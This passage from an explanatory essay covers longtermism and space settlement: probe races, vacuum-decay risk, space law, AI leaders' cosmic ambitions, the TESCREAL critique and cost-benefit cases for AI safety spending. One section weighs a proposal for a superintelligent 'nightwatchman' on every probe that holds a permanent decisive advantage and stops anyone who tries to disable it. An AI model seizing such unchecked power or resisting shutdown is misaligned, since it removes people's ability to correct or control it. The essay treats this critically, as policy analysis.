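His argument gives people a reason to take their time but no way to stop someone else from leaving. If two probes travel at half the speed of light and one leaves a century earlier, it stays 50 light years ahead. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe weighs only 35 tonnes at launch, so one unnoticed launch could start a rival expansion.

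A long reflection would therefore need an authority that could inspect industry across the solar system and stop every unauthorised launch, perhaps for thousands of years. The interceptors that a first mover might use to shut out its rivals would work equally well for stopping these launches. Supporters can reply that the authority would enforce only a ban on leaving, without imposing a view of the good. But its rulers would have had thousands of years to grow used to their power, and nobody outside could force them to give it up.

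### Colonies that nobody can police

Once colonies exist around distant stars, no central government can respond quickly to what they do. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor imagine one civilisation conquering an inhabited galaxy. Its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences rather than contribute to a distant war.

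Robin Hanson described another problem in 1998, which he called *burning the cosmic commons*. If the first to arrive can keep whatever they find, settlers have a reason to spend resources on speed, even if their rivals spend just as much and nobody gains ground. Suppose n civilisations race for an empty galaxy, and each wins a share in proportion to what it spends. If each spends the amount that is best for itself, given what the others spend, together they spend (n − 1)/n of a galaxy's worth of resources. Two civilisations would spend half a galaxy's worth and ten would spend 90%, though they could have agreed to the same equal split without spending anything.

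Extra speed takes a lot of energy but is worth having over long distances. Accelerating a probe to 99.99% of the speed of light takes about 11 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%, but on a journey of 100 million light years, the faster probe arrives a million years earlier. Settlers who cared only about expanding might come to dominate the frontier. However, Delaney and Taylor think it is quite unclear how much energy would be wasted, since it may not be possible to turn most of a star's energy into speed quickly.

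Stone has listed ways one colony might endanger all the others. In *vacuum decay*, a sufficiently violent event would create a bubble of space with different physical laws, which would expand at about the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Other dangers include self-replicating weapons, ideas that spread between societies and ruin them, and faster-than-light travel, which would allow attacks without warning. Most of these may be physically impossible. For billions of years, cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than any human accelerator can reach without destroying the universe, but an advanced civilisation might be able to do things that nature doesn't.

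If such dangers are real, the number of colonies makes them much worse. Suppose each of 100 billion colonies has a one-in-a-trillion chance every year of starting vacuum decay. The chance that at least one does is about 10% a year, and over a century it is nearly certain. This calculation assumes that the colonies' risks are independent. If the colonies all ran similar AI systems or came to share the same values, they might all avoid the dangerous experiment or all run it.

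The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres think dangers like these are a reason not to expand. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argues that space technology has already made the world more dangerous by giving it long-range nuclear missiles, and that settling the solar system would add new weapons. A country that can push an asteroid away from Earth, for example, can also push one towards it. He adds that settlers who depended on their rulers for air would be easy to oppress.

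Torres argued in 2018 that settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species with different religions and political systems. They would be too far apart to share a government and would have weapons that could destroy one another. Each would have reason to fear an attack and so to attack first. Torres concludes that expansion would probably cause enormous suffering and that people should delay it for as long as possible. By contrast, longtermists often argue that settling many worlds will make humanity safer.

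One reply is that space probably favours defenders. An invader has to carry its equipment across many light years and slow down at the end, while the defender has the resources of a whole star. Defenders could also put dust clouds in the way, which would be deadly to anything approaching at close to the speed of light. If conquest rarely succeeds, settlers have much less reason to strike first.

The reply works better against conquest than against destruction, because an attacker who only wants to destroy a planet doesn't need to slow down. At 99% of the speed of light, a one-kilogram object carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice as much as the largest bomb ever tested. If it came from 100 light years away, the light from its launch would arrive only a year before it did. A population scattered among millions of small habitats would be much harder to destroy than one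 living on a planet, but nothing would protect it from vacuum decay. Strong defences would also keep outsiders from stopping a colony that tortured its inhabitants, so suffering risks are as much of a problem in a peaceful galaxy as in a warlike one.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Delaney and Taylor propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent *nightwatchman*. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating astronomical suffering. They take the name from Nozick's minimal state, which protects people and property and does little else.

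To do this, the nightwatchman would need a permanent decisive strategic advantage inside its colony. Its powers would include:

- monitoring large industrial sites, computing and the creation of new superintelligences;
- stopping anyone who tried to break the code or disable it;
- preventing any probe from leaving without a nightwatchman of its own, or in breach of rules against wasteful racing;
- enforcing contracts between colonies, if both sides wanted it to;
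- perhaps collecting taxes for shared projects such as research or defence against aliens.

Delaney and Taylor imagine two traders, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, who each agree to use some of their resources to create what the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for more than two million years, and will have kept his side of the bargain in the meantime. A nightwatchman in each place, with the power to enforce contracts, could make sure that both kept their word.

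The proposal would also lock in whatever code people chose. A code that was too broad could prevent moral progress, and colonies would find ways round one that was too narrow. Delaney and Taylor want people to be able to update the code through a legitimate process, such as a vote of everyone affected. But collecting votes from other galaxies would take millions of years, and so would sending out the update. A quick method would have to let someone act without waiting for everyone, and anyone who gained control of it could rewrite the law for the entire civilisation.

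A fault in the nightwatchmen could be disastrous too. Suppose every design has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw. If all colonies use the same design, there is a 1% chance that all their nightwatchmen are defective. If they use 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one design is defective rises to 63%. Variety would be better if the main worry was nightwatchmen turning into tyrants, since on average only one design in 100 would fail, but worse if a single unguarded colony could destroy everyone.

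People may also object to living under constant surveillance, however well it works. Delaney and Taylor suggest that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer reach the others. Most of the lives ever lived might come after that point. But colonies would then be free to make their own inhabitants suffer.

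Delaney and Taylor say they would probably oppose their own proposal without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. They hope future engineers can build AI with mathematically provable limits. That is a very demanding condition. A proof can show that software follows a specification, but somebody still has to specify what counts as suffering or a legitimate vote, which are among the questions the long reflection is supposed to answer.

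### Who may own the stars

The nightwatchman idea comes from a supplement on space governance to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence. The supplement suggests it as one way to stop colonies from seizing "space resources that belong to others". Someone would therefore have to decide who owns the stars before the probes arrive, and existing law offers little guidance.

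The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits countries from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company digs up. In 2015, the United States passed a law allowing its citizens to own the resources they extract in space. According to the Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining*, the American position is that miners can own the pieces they remove from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. The article also reports anger that the country had bypassed the United Nations committee on outer space.

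The distinction works well enough for a small mine, but not for a machine that dismantles planets. Nobody could claim Mercury under the American rule, yet a company could take it apart and own every piece. The treaty also allows soft lock-out, because an operator can fill an orbit with satellites without claiming to own it. Hard lock-out would conflict with every country's right under the treaty to explore and use space freely. But the treaty's ban on weapons in orbit covers only nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction, so it doesn't prohibit the interceptors themselves.

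| | Outer Space Treaty | "AI 2040" supplement | Delaney and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No country may appropriate any part of space | Resources can belong to someone before settlers arrive | The code protects property, but its authors leave open who gets what |
| Main prohibitions | National appropriation; weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Sending probes to seize others' resources | The same, plus endangering the universe, creating astronomical suffering and wasteful racing |
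| Enforcement | Governments, through diplomacy and pressure | Possibly an AI on every probe | An AI on every probe, with overwhelming power |
| Can a member leave? | Yes, with a year's notice | Not if every probe carries the AI | No |

Vague rules about space can be dangerous well before anyone reaches another star. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition in space, or just uncertainty about who is liable for damage, could make a war between great powers more likely or start a race to build anti-satellite weapons.

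Countries are most likely to agree on how to share space while several still think they could lead. Once one country has the factories, the launch capacity and the interceptors, it has little to gain from a fair division. In a conversation described in the Forethought newsletter, Parrack and Davidson consider how the prospect of such a lead could shape a wider bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race takes place.

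## How the vision bears on the way AI is built today

Some people who could gain a lasting lead in AI have said what they want to do with it. Elon Musk wants a civilisation that runs on the full power of the Sun, while Dario Amodei mostly writes about curing diseases. Longtermism has influenced some of these plans a lot and others very little, though critics often treat them as one ideology.

### What the developers say

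Musk comes closest to the whole vision. On 2 February 2026, SpaceX acquired his AI company, xAI, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion, according to SatNews (2026). Musk wrote that the aim was "scaling to make a sentient sun" and carrying the light of consciousness to the stars (Fortune, 2026). In a 2023 discussion, he had described xAI's purpose more modestly as "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023).

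In the merger memo, which Telecompetitor quotes, he calls a million data-centre satellites a first step towards a *Kardashev II* civilisation, one that can use all the power of its star. In the later steps, which Universe Today quotes, factories on the Moon would launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year, and income from data centres in space would pay for "self-growing bases on the moon", a civilisation on Mars and eventually expansion into the universe.

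A thousand terawatts is about 55 times all the power people use now. If the factories added that much capacity every year but never grew, they would need almost four billion years to capture 1% of the Sun's output. Musk's "non-trivial percentage of the sun's power" therefore depends on the bases growing by themselves, through about 32 more doublings. He is counting on the same self-replicating industry as Armstrong and Sandberg.

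Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described an industrial explosion in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that if people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots could then run the whole supply chain from mines to chip factories, progress would be much faster. He also imagined people solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next. In *The Merge* (2017), he had guessed that humans would either merge with digital intelligence or fade away after creating it.

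Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, which resembles Forethought's forecast of a compressed century. Amodei considers mind uploading possible in principle, but he avoids discussing it or space travel because he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly wanted AI to succeed humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page argued with Musk at a party, calling digital life the natural next step in cosmic evolution and accusing Musk of being a "speciesist". Musk has since cited their quarrel as one of his reasons for co-founding OpenAI. These accounts come from other people, so they are weaker evidence of Page's views than his own writing would be.

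### Who is a longtermist

Someone can want fast growth or cities on Mars without caring much about people in a million years. In 2022, Musk called MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his philosophy, which makes him the nearest to a longtermist among these company heads. Altman has called effective altruism a deeply flawed movement. Dario Amodei has old ties to it, and Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. But Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said she doesn't identify with the label.

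| | Fast growth from AI | Expansion into space | Relation to longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Assumes it | His main theme | Has praised a longtermist book |
| Altman | Expects it | Mentions it in passing | Critical of effective altruism |
| Amodei | Expects it, especially in medicine | Avoids the subject | Personal ties, but no public commitment |
| Page, as others report | Unclear | Welcomes the spread of digital life | No clear link |
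| Coefficient Giving | Pays for research on it | Has paid institutes that study it | One of several causes it funds |

Coefficient Giving matters more to research on these ideas than to the building of AI. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it employed Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra when they wrote their reports on growth and AI, and it now employs Damon Binder. It also gave large grants to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg worked, and to the Global Priorities Institute.

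Much of the case for explosive growth and a vast future therefore comes from a small group with one main funder. That is a reason to want outside checks, though the same funder also supported sceptics, including David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, who both worked at the Global Priorities Institute.

### Does the vision descend from eugenics?

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru, founder of the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres coined the word *TESCREAL* for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to enhance human abilities. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create posthuman minds. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, whose community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, try to improve how they reason and make decisions.

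DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper. They trace the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among those building it, and that talk of "safety" helps them evade accountability.

Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Showing that today's AI developers share eugenicists' attitudes would take evidence about the developers themselves, such as surveys or hiring records. It would be harder still to show that the ideology drives the race to build AGI. Globaia's summary of the paper notes that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. Profit and national rivalry could explain much of what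 they do, and Chinese companies with no obvious connection to effective altruism are also trying to build AGI.

Ozy Brennan makes a different objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as the idea that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay leads to deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without wanting posthuman minds.

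Brennan adds that longtermists rarely act on their wildest thought experiments. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, is a counterexample. Brennan replies that every large movement contains people who do evil things, and that effective altruists condemned him. This is only partly convincing, because they had promoted him and accepted his money before the fraud came out.

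The vision's intellectual ancestry can help identify which premises need checking. Derek Shiller's argument for replacing humanity, for instance, assumes that designers can identify human flaws and leave them out, and eugenicists were badly wrong about what counted as a flaw. But even a complete account of that ancestry wouldn't show that the vision is wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who helped found modern statistics, and the correlation coefficient is still a valid tool.

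Gebru and Torres also recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of AGI. An engineer could accept this recommendation without accepting any of their historical claims.

### Does it distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords and adds that wealthy countries worry about future suffering while ignoring the actual suffering of people in poorer ones.

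Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

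The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000 people) | Experiment 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
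| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The −0.42 result is the only sign of distraction. It was not quite statistically significant after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

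This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people can report both worries on a questionnaire without giving up either, whereas a regulator with twenty staff has to choose which to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

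A British decision partly supports the critics. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the new priorities included cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, which are also present harms.

Extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that communication focused on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for talking about nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health.

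### Do a few people decide for everyone?

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raised this objection from inside the field. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* (2021) warned about the dangers of taking exceptional actions to prevent catastrophes and asked researchers to make room for different values. In the 2024 version, they say that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. This approach uses the broad definition of an existential catastrophe, under which never settling space would count as one. They argue that most people don't share the values behind this definition, and that these values suit elites who are adding to the risk.

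Survey evidence suggests that most people do not at first see human extinction as uniquely bad. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a study in which only 23% of people judged it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. So the longtermist view is unusual, but many people move towards it when they think about a good future. These responses do not show whether people would pay for such a future.

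A defender can say that every small field attracts people with unusual values, and that longtermists have little influence almost everywhere else. That is a fair defence of a research institute or a private donation, but not of the decision to build a superintelligence, which would affect everyone. The objection then applies equally to developers who have never read any longtermism.

The concentration of funding makes criticism harder. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper's publication, partly because they feared that criticising leading effective altruists would mean losing grants. This is one side's account, but it is what one would expect in a field with so few funders.

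### Does it excuse racing?

People who worried about AI helped start several of the companies now competing to build it, and also made some of the loudest calls to slow its development.

| | Part in building AI | Part in calls for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Reportedly introduced DeepMind's founders to an early investor; Altman says he got many people interested in AGI | Wants an indefinite pause |
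| Musk | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and founded xAI in 2023 | Signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause |
| Open Philanthropy | Gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board | Has funded AI safety research for years |
| Anthropic's founders | Left OpenAI to start another leading AI company | Amodei called in 2026 for the industry to pace itself |

Musk's case is the most awkward. He registered xAI in the same month as the pause letter, and when he presented the company that July, he said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

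On Bostrom's figures, a tiny gain in safety outweighs a ten-year delay, so longtermist arithmetic does not justify speed for its own sake. The usual excuse for speed is that someone else will build AI anyway, and less carefully. The founders of each new company can believe that theirs will be the most careful, though at most one company can be. Shulman and Thornley, who are longtermists themselves, describe a *winner's curse*, in which the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead.

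No one can know for certain how AI would have developed without the safety movement, but the movement probably brought the race to build AGI forward in the early years, when few investors took AGI seriously and small amounts of money and encouragement made a large difference. It explains less about the race since ChatGPT, because huge companies have joined it for ordinary commercial reasons. Effective accelerationists also want faster development, and they don't need a safety argument to justify it.

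### Does it serve its holders' interests?

Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* that a promise of salvation through technology suits the people who sell the technology. He says it treats every problem as one their products can solve and makes endless growth look like a moral cause.

The SpaceX merger fits his description well. SatNews reports that some saw it as a "bailout" for xAI, which was burning through billions of dollars and gained the support of a profitable company. SpaceX was also planning to sell shares to the public, and heise online's *Elon Musk merges SpaceX with xAI* suggests that the cosmic language could help the sale. Musk has combined his businesses before. According to a second Fortune report (2026), Tesla bought SolarCity and xAI bought the social network X. The report puts his fortune at $768 billion, citing Forbes.

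None of this means that Musk is insincere. He founded SpaceX in 2002 with Mars in mind, when starting a rocket company was a major financial risk. But he has a financial interest in his forecasts, so they still need checking by someone who doesn't. His date for cheap AI computing in space is optimistic but not absurd, since it is only a year or two earlier than the one Parrack and Moorhouse give if Starship stays on schedule.

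Self-interest explains much less well where the ideas came from. Moravec and Bostrom were not selling satellites, though researchers do have careers and grants to protect.

### AI safety for people alive now

Someone could accept every criticism so far and still want governments to spend more on AI safety. The economist Wim Naudé comes close to this position. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he called existential risk from AI "still science fiction" and complained of longtermists' "Pascalian fanaticism", but urged economists to study the risk instead of leaving it to longtermists.

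Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed case. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. Toby Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% a decade.
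2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so an American's chance of dying in one this decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
3. A package of precautions costing less than $400 billion would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
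5. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes the test even if future generations and foreigners count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

The package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which they don't test separately. Their figures imply that this spending would pay for itself, counting only the benefits to Americans alive today, if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 50,000. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000. At that rate, $10 billion would lower it by one in 10,000, five times the reduction needed, although this guess covers a whole century.

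Both sets of numbers are judgements, and a sceptic can reject them. If the risk from AI is only 0.1% a century, or about one in 10,000 this decade, spending $10 billion has to remove a fifth of it to be worthwhile. The case without longtermism therefore depends much more on the danger being fairly large and fairly near, because someone who counts only living people can't multiply a tiny risk by an astronomical future, as a longtermist can.

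Cost-benefit analysis also gives weaker support for a pause in AI development. Suppose a pause cost the United States 1% of its output for ten years, or roughly $3 trillion. To justify that cost on the same cautious figures, the pause would have to lower the decade's risk by almost half a percentage point. Ord's estimate implies that the total risk from AI over the decade is only about one percentage point. The analysis could still favour a pause, but only for someone who expected it to work very well.

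The argument also gives no reason to settle space, fill it with digital minds or guard against a bad regime in the distant future. It supports *refuges*, shelters from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If every American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss might instead raise taxes sharply and cut pensions and medical care, which Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept.

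They argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best precautions come first and later ones have less risk left to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

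A critic might suspect that the argument in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) is longtermism in disguise, since Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy and Thornley was then at the Global Priorities Institute. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists should commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics and not lobby privately for more. On their view, longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care about the distant future, but governments should spend only what those citizens are willing to pay.
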